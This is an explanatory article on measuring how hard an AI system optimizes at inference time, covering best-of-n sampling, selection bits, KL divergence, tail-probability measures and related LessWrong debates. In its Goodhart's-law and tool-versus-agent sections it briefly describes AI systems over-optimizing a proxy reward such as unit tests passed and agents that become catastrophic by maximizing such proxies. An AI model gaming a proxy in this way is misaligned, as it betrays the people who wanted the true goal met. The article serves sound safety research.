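# Measuring how hard an AI system optimizes at inference time: selection bits and divergence from a base policy

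## What does it mean to measure how hard a system optimizes?

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal parameters on large amounts of data, then run it on new inputs, which is called inference. During inference the parameters stay fixed, but a system can still improve its output by producing several outputs and keeping the best, or by searching ahead through possible continuations before committing to one. Both are forms of optimization, and researchers have proposed several ways to quantify how hard a system optimizes when it does either.

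Suppose a user asks a language model about the side effects of a drug. The model writes 16 answers, which differ because it picks each piece of text at random, using probabilities it computes. A separate program scores the answers, and the system shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling, here with n = 16.

Each of the 16 answers is a candidate. The base policy is the probability distribution that the candidates come from. It gives the chance that the model writes each possible answer when nothing selects among the results. ("Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. Many papers call the base policy the "reference policy" or "reference model.") The base policy depends on which selection is being studied. If the question is how much choosing among a chatbot's 16 answers adds, the base policy is the chatbot as it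 stands, even if it has already gone through months of training in helpfulness.

The scorer is whatever ranks the candidates. For code it may be a suite of tests, and for chess a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. For the drug question it would probably be a reward model, a second neural network that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use a prediction because, as OpenAI researchers explain in a 2022 post on Goodhart's law, it is too costly to have people carefully check every candidate for the helpfulness and factual accuracy the company wants. The score that the system maximizes is called the proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the true reward.

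The scorer's reward and the true reward sometimes coincide, as when a mathematics problem has a known answer and a program can compare each candidate with it. More often they differ, and a scorer that looks objective may still be a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the number of unit tests passed as one possible proxy reward for a coding agent, though the agent's owner presumably wants working software. The true reward is also somewhat idealized. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) assumes for its analysis that a true reward function exists and that the system can reach it only through a learned reward model. But the paper also notes that people usually just compare answers in pairs, which leaves it unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering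 those comparisons imply.

Goodhart's law, from economics, states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example of the 16 answers, the harder a system selects on the proxy reward, the less reliable a high score may be as a sign of high true reward.

### Halvings, bits and nats

Most of the literature measures selection by the logarithm of the number of candidates rather than the number itself. A base-2 logarithm counts how many times the number must be halved to reach 1, and each halving is one bit. The 16 candidates in the example become 8, then 4, then 2, then 1, which is 4 bits. A thousand candidates come to almost 10 bits and a million to almost 20.

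The same count works for probabilities. If one answer in 16 is good enough, a random pick has a 1-in-16 chance of being good, which is again 4 bits. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) uses bits this way when it says that an optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a target covering a millionth of the possibilities.

Because bits are logarithmic, they add up over successive selections. If one filter passes one answer in 16, and an independent filter passes one in 8 of those that remain, together they pass one in 128, which is 4 plus 3, or 7 bits. The logarithm also hides how quickly the number of answers grows, since each extra bit doubles the number of candidates needed. Going from one candidate to two takes one extra answer, while going from 16 to 32 takes 16.

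Mathematicians often prefer the natural logarithm, which counts divisions by e (about 2.718) instead of by 2 and gives results in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats, so the choice among 16 candidates is 4 bits, or about 2.77 nats. Both units measure the same quantity, but papers frequently write "log" without naming the base, so readers have to check which unit each paper uses before comparing figures.

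### KL divergence

A count of candidates is available only where there are candidates to count. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions directly and so applies to any system whose outputs have shifted, whatever shifted them. For every possible output x, take the probability of x under the new distribution, divide it by the probability under the base policy, and take the logarithm of that ratio. Then average these logarithms, weighting each output by how often the new distribution produces it:

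KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(x) · log [ new(x) / base(x) ]

A coin is enough to show the arithmetic. The base is a fair coin, and the new distribution is a bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads has become 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588. Tails has become 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 0.2 is −1.609. The bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, so the average is

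0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats,

or about 0.53 bits. For comparison, a coin that always lands heads has a divergence of exactly 1 bit from a fair one, because two equally likely results have shrunk to one. By this measure the 90/10 coin has gone roughly half of the way.

The figure also measures evidence. Someone who knows that the coin is either fair or bent in this way, and who watches the bent one, gains on average 0.53 bits of evidence per toss that it is bent. Ten tosses give an average of 5.3 bits, a likelihood ratio of about 40 to 1. In this sense, KL divergence measures how quickly an observer could tell the new behaviour from the old.

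The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the new distribution can produce something that has zero probability under the base policy. It also depends on which distribution is the base. If the bent coin is the base and the fair coin is the new distribution, the result is 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. Researchers measuring optimization nearly always follow the direction used here, from the base policy to the system's final behaviour, and average over what the system now does.

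A language model's outputs are whole answers, and there are far too many to list. If the model can compute the probability of its own text, researchers sample answers from the new policy and average the logarithm of the ratio over the sample. Sometimes the divergence can be calculated without sampling. OpenAI's post describes a system that draws answers until one falls into some acceptable set, then returns it. If one answer in 16 is acceptable, every acceptable answer becomes 16 times as likely as before, and every other answer is never returned. The ratio is 16 for every answer the system can return, so the divergence is the logarithm of 16, or 4 bits. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is a slightly different operation. Its divergence is less than 4 bits, and there is an exact formula for it.

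### Compute, selection and change in behaviour

"How hard does a system optimize?" can refer to at least three quantities, and much confusion comes from measuring one of them to answer a question about another.

The compute used is the easiest quantity to measure. In the example, if each answer runs to 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model writes 8,000 tokens instead of the 500 needed for a single answer, and the scorer uses additional compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, counts all the tokens a model reads, writes and reasons with during one attempt at a task, but not the tokens of the models that grade the results. The team allowed 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge for which published evaluations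 typically allow about 64,000, and 100 million in a simulated network attack.

A token count doesn't show how a model used its tokens. Sriraman and Block distinguish parallel scaling, where a model samples many outputs and one is selected, from serial scaling, where a model reasons within one much longer output. The 16 drug answers are an example of parallel scaling. A single answer written after 7,500 tokens of reasoning uses as many tokens in total, but involves no selection among finished answers. McFadyen and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed budget and found that spreading it over several separate attempts helped most on question-answering tests and least on tasks such as software engineering, where a model works in an environment that keeps its state from one step to the next.

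Selection bits measure how much selection a system applied. They are the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates it chose from, or of 1/q when it keeps the top fraction q, so best-of-16 applies 4 bits. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats optimization pressure similarly, as a cut-off on the proxy that admits a smaller top fraction of the options as pressure increases, with the strongest pressure in the limit where the fraction goes to zero. Yudkowsky's essay insists on keeping such a figure separate from the resources used to achieve it. Yudkowsky objects to a suggestion that one might quantify an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, because these are resources the system uses. He argues that one should measure what the optimization achieved and then divide by the resources used.

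KL divergence measures change in behaviour, specifically how far the distribution of final outputs has moved from the base policy. In its post, OpenAI interprets the divergence as the amount of optimization done. It remains a standard measure, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest gain in expected reward possible for a given divergence from the base model. It must be popular partly because it puts best-of-n and reinforcement learning on a common scale, although a model trained with reinforcement learning may write only one answer when it runs, with no selection among candidates.

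A system can score high on one of these quantities and low on another, and none of them includes the true reward. A system that picked the worst of its 16 answers would use as much compute, apply as many bits of selection and, barring ties, move as far from its base policy as a system that picked the best.

### Why anyone wants the number

The interest is partly practical, since anyone who pays for inference would like to know what the money buys. The safety interest comes from a dispute about "tool" and "agent" AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the distinction in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research organization concerned with AI risk. Both kinds of system calculate which action would maximize some parameter, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the result for a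 person to use or ignore. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose, and Karnofsky expected that even a very intelligent tool would be far safer than an agent.

On this account, a tool and an agent both start as in the drug example, by generating options, scoring them and keeping the best. Critics of the tool proposal concentrated on this step. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of friendliness*, had already argued that a machine built only to answer questions would need a powerful optimization process inside it to acquire knowledge and handle information efficiently. Karnofsky knew the argument and dismissed it as vague in the part of his critique that circulates separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, because he thought it left the comparison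 with ordinary software unanswered.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, also from 2012, was more specific. A real route planner does not score every possible route, because there are too many. It would use a method such as A* search, which extends the most promising partial routes first. With the faster variants, the resulting route depends on both the search method and the scores. Displaying the result also does not show how it was chosen. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A choice among a billion options is about 30 bits, compared with 4 for the drug answers, but in both cases a person sees one recommendation on a screen.

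*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, extends the point to neural networks. A network may select which parts of its input to work on and how long to compute before it answers, and Gwern argues that a sufficiently capable tool will contain search and planning processes that are quite intelligent. The dispute continues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a safer path than the agents companies are now building. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to a book on AI risk, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents.

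A system that only answers questions may do a little choosing or an enormous amount, which raises the questions of how much a given system does and whether more is more dangerous. There is a theoretical reason to think it could be. Marklund and colleagues describe conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe, but an agent that is extremely competent at maximizing a fixed proxy reward based on outcomes causes a catastrophe. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results. However, their theorems concern capability, and applying them to bits or nats requires a further argument. Another argument is needed to connect either unit with goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains what a system does.

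## Can optimization be measured by how improbable the outcome was?

Judging whether bits of optimization are dangerous requires a definition of those bits that works for any system. Yudkowsky (2008) proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power*, based on how likely a result at least as good as the system's would have been without the system. The less likely it was, the more the system optimized. The definition requires no list of candidates and no access to the system's workings, so in principle it applies to natural selection as well as to a chatbot. It also accounts for quality, which selection bits and KL divergence do not. A system that displayed the worst of its 16 answers would score close to zero. Most of the later debate took place in posts and comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many ideas in AI safety first appeared.

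### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation needs a preference ordering and a measure over outcomes. The ordering ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best without giving the size of the gaps between them. The measure assigns each outcome its share of the whole space. If there are finitely many outcomes, the simplest measure counts them all equally.

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight, counting the one achieved, are at least that good. That fraction is 1/4, and its negative base-2 logarithm is 2, so the system scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the raw numbers become unmanageable. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

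If every outcome counts equally, listing impossible outcomes can inflate the measure. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), a reader imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break. Anything that ranked the lawful outcome first would then look like a very strong optimizer. Similarly, adding 56 impossible outcomes to the bottom of the list of eight would raise the second-best outcome's score from 2 bits to 5.

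The remedy is to weight each outcome by its probability when the optimizer is absent. These probabilities make up the default distribution, p, and the score of an outcome x becomes

bits(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summing over every outcome y at least as good as x.

The sum is the chance that the default process does at least as well as the system did. Statisticians call this a tail probability, so we can call Yudkowsky's optimization power a "tail-probability measure". Impossible outcomes now add nothing to the sum. The score also depends on how rare good outcomes are by default. If the top two of the eight outcomes each have a default probability of 1/64, the second best scores 5 bits.

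When an action has several possible outcomes, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel take a weighted average of the bits for each outcome, where the weights are the probabilities that the action leads to them. With eight equally likely outcomes, an action that leads half the time to the best (3 bits) and half the time to the fourth best (1 bit) scores 2 bits, the same as an action that always leads to the second best.

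For the chatbot that picks from 16 answers about a drug, the base policy can serve as the default distribution, and the scorer can rank the answers. If one sample from the base policy has a 1-in-16 chance of scoring at least as high as the displayed answer, that answer represents 4 bits of optimization. The average across many best-of-16 selections is not exactly 4 bits.

### Choosing the default distribution

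The phrase "without the system" is ambiguous. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, asks whether it means that the matter composing the system is gone, or that the matter is there but doing nothing. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" would mean for evolution or a forest fire.

One commenter suggested using random noise in place of the system's output as the baseline. If an AI can affect the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, it could send any of 2 to the power of a billion signals each second, and random noise makes them all equally likely. This usefully separates optimization from physical strength. A paralysed person would not score lower for failing to raise an arm, because no signal from the brain would have raised it. Altair replied that random output is often destructive and so makes a poor neutral baseline. A car with randomly operated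 controls jerks around and hits things, so a car with no driver would get credit for optimization just by staying still.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) describes a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from an imaginary planet. An observer who knows nothing might think the samples are equally likely to end up anywhere in the region of space containing both planets, which makes their safe return extremely improbable. An observer who takes the launch site and the energy in the fuel as given will spread the probability over far fewer paths, so the same landing counts for fewer bits. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective way to choose between baselines.

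This difficulty is smaller for language models, because researchers can run the base policy and sample from it. But more than one policy could serve as the base. Suppose that one in 16 of a chatbot's answers is as good as the one displayed, but only one in 4,096 answers from the same model before it was trained to be helpful. The displayed answer scores 4 bits against the chatbot and 12 bits against the earlier model, and the extra 8 bits reflect the training. Both figures are correct, but neither means much unless the base is named.

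### Does optimization vanish when someone understands the system?

Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected to its reliance on probabilities. Someone who knows exactly how a system works can predict what it will do. If optimization is measured by how surprising the outcome is, then a system optimizes less the better the observer understands it. A system might not count as an optimizer to the programmers who wrote it, and nothing would count as one to someone with complete knowledge.

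Altair replied that the probability in the formula assumes there is no optimizer. Learning about the optimizer makes its success less surprising, but it does not change what would probably have happened without it. Another reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner thinks the room would have a 1-in-2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it, even if the owner was certain it would succeed. The score goes up if the owner becomes more confident that the room would otherwise stay messy. One could also replace the owner's beliefs with a controlled experiment that sets up the same messy room with and without the robot.

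Baker also compared the measure to defining "atom" by how well the hypothesis that atoms exist predicts the world. Such a definition might pick out the right things and still fail to explain what an atom is. Altair answered that the measure gives an amount and was never meant as a definition. Length, similarly, shows how much of an object there is, but nobody would define an object as a thing that has length. On Altair's account, optimization itself is what happens when a system's state moves up an ordering.

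The replies answer the objection that knowledge destroys optimization, but the measure still depends on a default distribution. Another commenter thought that finding the right one was basically the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Assigning it the right default probability in each place requires already knowing a good deal about what makes tasks easy or hard, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal.

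### Improbable results and difficult ones

The same commenter imagined two buttons that take equal effort to press. One brings about the best possible world, and the other delivers a taco. If the default process would produce the best world once in a billion tries, and something at least as good as the taco half the time, pressing the first button scores about 30 bits and pressing the second scores 1 bit. The commenter objected that the measure depends only on the final state and not on how the system got there.

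The choice of default again causes part of the trouble. The buttons already exist, and whoever built the first one presumably did most of the optimizing. If the default is to press one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. This default measures only what the person choosing contributes, much as using the chatbot as the base measures only what choosing among its answers contributes.

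Two outcomes can also score the same number of bits when one is much harder to achieve, and no choice of default removes every such case. A comment on John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) describes a wall with 100 cubby-holes, in ten rows of ten, and ten heavy rocks. If each hole holds at most one rock, there are about 17 trillion ways to place them, so any single arrangement scores about 44 bits under a uniform default. Filling the top row scores the same as filling the bottom row, though it takes much more lifting. An example in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compares two programs. One finds the number that must be added to x to give z, which only requires subtraction. The other finds values that make a complicated logical expression true, which can be extremely hard. If the problems are set up so that a random guess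 is equally likely to solve either, the two programs score the same.

Yudkowsky faced a version of this objection in 2008. A commenter felt that finding the highest of many peaks should count for more than climbing a single hill, even if both results were equally improbable. Yudkowsky answered that this was an attempt to measure effort, which varies with the searcher, since a problem that defeats one mind may be trivial for another. He added that a program could now play provably correct checkers mechanically from the opening position. If effort were the measure, checkers would then require no optimization, which he thought absurd.

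This defence of the definition seems fair, but it limits the definition's use. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) points out that informal arguments about AI risk are largely about speed and computing capacity, and that the debate over the measure ignored computational complexity, the theory of how many steps problems require. A score in bits can show how unusual an AI system's answer was, but other measurements are needed to show whether the system could do the same on a harder problem, or how much computing it would need.

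### The score as evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky also intended the figure as a measure of evidence for an optimizer, since a highly optimized result would be very surprising without one. But an observer can invent the preference after seeing the result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. To correct for this, Yudkowsky counts the bits needed to describe the preference against the hypothesis that an optimizer was at work. Specifying the sequence also takes 30 bits, so the hypothesis gains no support. When an AI system selects with a scorer, the ordering exists before the result, so this problem arises only if the observer has to guess the system's goal from its behaviour.

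Another commenter compared the measure to the p-value, which gives the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though it has only a 1-in-1,024 chance of arising by default. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the probability of the actual result with an optimizer and its probability without one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this kind of ratio, so it is the better guide to how easily an observer could detect a change in behaviour.

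### How much better was the result?

The tail-probability measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, not how much better one is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* observes that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Similarly, Altair's 2012 post notes that two systems may achieve equally good results, with the same default probability of doing better, even though only one of them missed outcomes that were enormously better.

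An example from *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) shows how the ranking can mislead. Three outcomes are equally likely by default, and their utilities, which measure how good they are, are 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome. Another gives equal chances of the worst and the best. The guarantee has the higher expected utility (the probability-weighted average), 3 against 2, but it scores only 0.58 bits, while the gamble scores the average of 0 and 1.58, which is 0.79. Leaving the default in place averages 0.72 bits, so an action that improves on the default can score lower than doing nothing.

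A measure based on utilities might avoid this, but utilities have no natural unit or zero. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies using utilities by showing that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximizing expected utility. Those choices determine the utilities except for their unit and zero, since multiplying all the utilities by 10 or adding 100 to each leaves every choice the same. A measure of optimization should therefore give the same answer after either change.

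Altair's 2012 proposal fails this test. Altair wanted the score to have the same sign as the change in expected utility and constant optimization to produce exponential growth. The proposed score therefore divides the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility. In a before-and-after version, raising expected utility from 1 to 2 scores 1. If we add 100 to every utility, the same improvement goes from 101 to 102 and scores about 0.01. Altair suggested that utility might have an intrinsic zero, at the point where an optimizer has no resources left to act with.

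MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring each utility from the worst possible outcome. Their formula is minus the logarithm of the fraction of default expected utility, counted from that floor, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the three-outcome example, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. They rejected the formula because adding an impossible outcome with a terrible utility would change the score. With an impossible outcome at −1,000, the best outcome's fraction falls to about a third and its score rises to 1.58 bits, the value on the tail-probability measure. They write that such an outcome could make the score arbitrarily low, which gets the direction wrong, but their objection still holds because an impossible outcome should not affect the score.

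### Utility as the length of a description

Wentworth's 2021 post also connects utility with bits, but through code length. An efficient code uses short strings for common things and longer strings for rare ones, as Morse code uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". In an ideal code, something with probability P gets a string of −log₂ P bits. Wentworth proposes writing the code for the world one wants. Someone who wants a house on a plot of land would give "house" a short string and "pile of lumber" a long one. Building the house then shortens the description of the plot.

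Wentworth shows that any utility function over a finite number of outcomes can generate such a code. Each outcome gets a weight of 2 raised to the power of its utility, and dividing that weight by the total gives the outcome's probability. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 give weights of 1, 8 and 16, probabilities of 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and code lengths of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the code by one bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected code length.

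Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 leaves the preferences unchanged but makes the best outcome's code 8 bits shorter than the worst one's, instead of 4. Wentworth notes that the construction allows this rescaling. As MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude, the "extra bits" that one action achieves over another are just extra units of utility, and anyone can make their number as large as they like by rescaling the utilities.

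Wentworth also splits the expected length into the entropy of the actual outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are, and the KL divergence between the actual distribution and the one that the code describes. This divergence shrinks as the optimizer succeeds because the code describes the desired world. The divergence that researchers calculate for language models usually grows instead, because it measures how far the model has moved from a base policy.

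### Six requirements and what they force

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel approach the problem from the other end, by listing what a good measure would have to do. They were hoping for something like Claude Shannon's theory of information, which starts from a few reasonable requirements and arrives at a useful new quantity. Their measure takes a default distribution, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function, and returns a score. They set six formal requirements:

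- **Continuity:** the score has no sudden jumps as any of the three inputs changes.
- **Invariance under positive scaling:** multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change the score.
- **Invariance under translation:** adding the same number to every utility does not change it either.
- **Zero for unchanged expected utility:** an action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores 0.
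- **Strict monotonicity:** an action with higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
- **Convex-linearity:** if chance decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Convex-linearity holds when each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. In Shannon's theory, for example, each message carries some amount of information, and entropy is the average amount. An informal seventh requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it should not merely restate expected utility.

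The six formal requirements are compatible with one another, but together they leave very little room. By convex-linearity, there must be some score for each outcome. In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the middle outcome has the same expected utility as a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst. Strict monotonicity and continuity mean that the two must score the same. The middle outcome's score must then lie three quarters of the way from the worst outcome's score to the best one's, exactly where its utility lies. The same argument works for any outcome between two others, so the scores are the utilities with a different unit and zero. The requirement about unchanged expected utility fixes the zero, which leaves

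score = c × (expected utility under the action − expected utility under the default).

The factor c is positive. It may depend on the default distribution but cannot depend on the action, and it must shrink when the utilities grow so that rescaling cancels out. One option is to divide by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. A commenter on the earlier post had suggested two others that also fit this form, dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the default or by the largest possible improvement.

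The authors call the result only "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet all seven requirements, because some ingenious choice of c might still prove interesting. But c could help only with comparisons between different tasks or baselines. Within a single task, c is constant, so the score adds no information beyond expected utility. For best-of-n, the score would be the average gain in reward over the base policy, expressed in different units.

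### Garrabrant's least disturbance

If six requirements are too many, one has to go. The tail-probability measure gives up three, since it fails continuity, strict monotonicity and the requirement about unchanged expected utility. *Optimisation Measures* presents a proposal from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that gives up only convex-linearity. It starts from "disturbance", meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of anyone's goals, and uses KL divergence to measure it. The optimization in an action is the least disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good:

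score = the smallest KL(default ‖ q), over all distributions q with expected utility at least as high as the action's.

If the action makes things worse, the score is negative, and its size is the least divergence needed to get from the action's distribution back to one as good as the default. Divergence beyond what the action's result required doesn't raise the score, so the measure might also help detect wasted divergence.

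In the three-outcome example, guaranteeing the middle outcome gives an expected utility of 3. A much smaller change gives the same expected utility by moving the probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/6 for the worst outcome, 1/3 for the middle and 1/2 for the best. The size of this smaller change, 0.14 bits, is the action's score. The table compares three measures on this example, and the rescaled version divides by the full range of utilities, 4.

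| Effect of the action | Expected utility | Tail-probability measure | Rescaled expected utility | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the default | 2.33 | 0.72 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Middle outcome guaranteed | 3 | 0.58 bits | 0.17 | 0.14 bits |
| Even chances of worst and best | 2 | 0.79 bits | −0.08 | −0.02 bits |
| Best outcome guaranteed | 4 | 1.58 bits | 0.42 | infinite |

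The score is infinite because Garrabrant's formula, as given in the post, averages over the default distribution. Computed this way, the divergence is infinite for any new distribution that rules out an outcome possible under the default. Researchers studying language models usually average over the new distribution instead, which gives a divergence of 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) for guaranteeing the best of three equally likely outcomes. According to the post, other measures of disturbance are possible.

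Because Garrabrant's measure is not convex-linear, the score of a mixture of actions can differ from the average of their scores. Suppose a coin is fair by default, heads is the better result, and an action raises the chance of heads to 90%. The measure gives this action 0.74 bits. If someone takes the action only half the time and otherwise does nothing, the overall chance of heads is 70%, which scores 0.13 bits, although the average of 0.74 and 0 is 0.37. The measure therefore can't be computed by scoring each outcome and averaging the scores. The tail-probability measure can score the one answer that a chatbot displays, while Garrabrant's requires the whole distribution of answers the chatbot might have displayed.

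### Are utilities the right starting point?

A commenter questioned the strict monotonicity requirement using the example of someone who wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity makes it the greater feat of optimization, even though the robbery may be harder to carry out. The tail-probability measure gives the same ranking, because the job ranks higher in the person's preferences. A reply conceded that difficulty is reasonable to measure, but suggested that people may want to give credit only for useful optimization.

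Altair tried to use utilities in 2012 but later came to think that optimization does not need them. Suppose five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. Choosing between a gamble that yields B or D and one that yields A or E requires some idea of how much better E is than D. An agent that plans under uncertainty has to make such choices, but Altair argues that natural selection does not, because it just generates mutations, some of which die out. Best-of-n does not have to make them either, since it keeps the highest-scoring candidate however narrow the lead.

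Orderings have their own limitations when a system acts over time. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) considers how to combine a system's positions in an ordering at successive moments. Positions can't be added or averaged, so one can only pick one moment, such as the worst, the best or the median. Judging by the worst moment would make the best agent the one that lets its situation deteriorate least. The post suggests converting each position into bits, as Altair does, because bits can be added. The conversion requires choosing a probability distribution over the states.

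## How much selection does picking the best of n candidates apply?

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the candidates, so it avoids the difficulties that come with utilities. It is also simple enough that selection bits, KL divergence and the average tail-probability score can each be written as a formula in n. The formula for KL divergence, log n − (n−1)/n nats, dates back to at least 2020 and is used as the horizontal axis in many graphs about reward models. It is an upper bound, and for some questions it is far too high, but papers treated it as exact for several years.

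### The largest of n random ranks

Each possible answer has a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's output that scores no higher. An answer of rank 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the model writes. If the model has so many possible answers that it never writes the same one twice, and no two answers get the same score, then the rank of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Drawing n answers and keeping the best is then equivalent to drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping the largest.

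The largest of the n numbers is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the largest number is the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹. A single random draw has a density of 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the likelihood ratio, the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the likelihood of an answer of rank u. With 16 candidates, the very best answer becomes 16 times as likely, an answer of rank 0.83 stays about as likely, and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

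KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the system returns. The logarithm of n·uⁿ⁻¹ is log n + (n−1) log u, and the average of log u for the largest of n draws is −1/n. This gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The first term, log n, is the divergence for a system that samples only from the top 1/n of its answers, which makes each of those answers n times as likely. Best-of-n is less strict. With 16 candidates, for example, there is about a 36% chance that none comes from the top sixteenth, and the system then returns a worse answer. The second term corrects for this and is always less than 1 nat. OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law mentions log n as the naive guess and calls it roughly correct.

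Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) use the same density in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* and also assume that rewards are distinct. They find the reward distributions for which best-of-n is exactly the policy with the highest expected reward for its divergence.

### Three numbers for the same choice

Under the tail-probability measure from *Measuring Optimization Power*, an answer of rank u scores −log(1 − u), because a random answer has a 1 − u chance of doing at least as well. The score of a single random answer follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Lifetimes follow the same distribution when a component is equally likely to fail at any moment, however old it is.

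The score for best-of-n is the largest of n such scores, which corresponds to the time until the last of n components fails. Suppose that each component lasts a year on average. The first failure comes after an average of 1/n of a year, because n components are at risk. The next takes a further 1/(n−1), and so on until a single component is left, which takes another full year. The average score is therefore

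Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which mathematicians call the nth harmonic number.

The table compares the measures at values of n that researchers have used. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained models to answer questions by browsing the web. They chose n = 4, 16 and 64 for their small, medium and large models because these values used compute efficiently. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to 1,000 candidates and then to 60,000.

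| Candidates, n | Selection bits, log₂ n | log n (nats) | KL formula (nats) | Average tail-probability score, Hₙ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 3.38 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 4.74 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 7.49 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 11.58 |

In the first row, a single answer drawn at random, with no selection, has an average tail-probability score of one nat (1.44 bits), even though its KL divergence is zero. The average is positive because a random answer lands in the top half of the distribution half the time and in the top tenth one time in ten, and the score includes this luck. Anyone who reports an average tail-probability score should therefore compare it with the base policy's score, not with zero.

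For the chatbot that picks from 16 answers about a drug, selection is 4 bits, KL divergence is 2.65 bits and the average tail-probability score is 4.88 bits. A random answer has, on average, a 1-in-17 chance of being at least as good as the best of 16, and the logarithm of 17 is only 4.09 bits. The average score is higher because the logarithm is taken for each displayed answer before averaging. Occasionally the displayed answer is so good that only one random answer in a thousand would match it, and such cases raise the average more than ordinary cases lower it.

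If the chatbot showed the worst of its 16 answers instead, only the tail-probability score would change. It would average 1/16 of a nat (0.09 bits), because the lowest of 16 scores corresponds to the first failure among 16 components.

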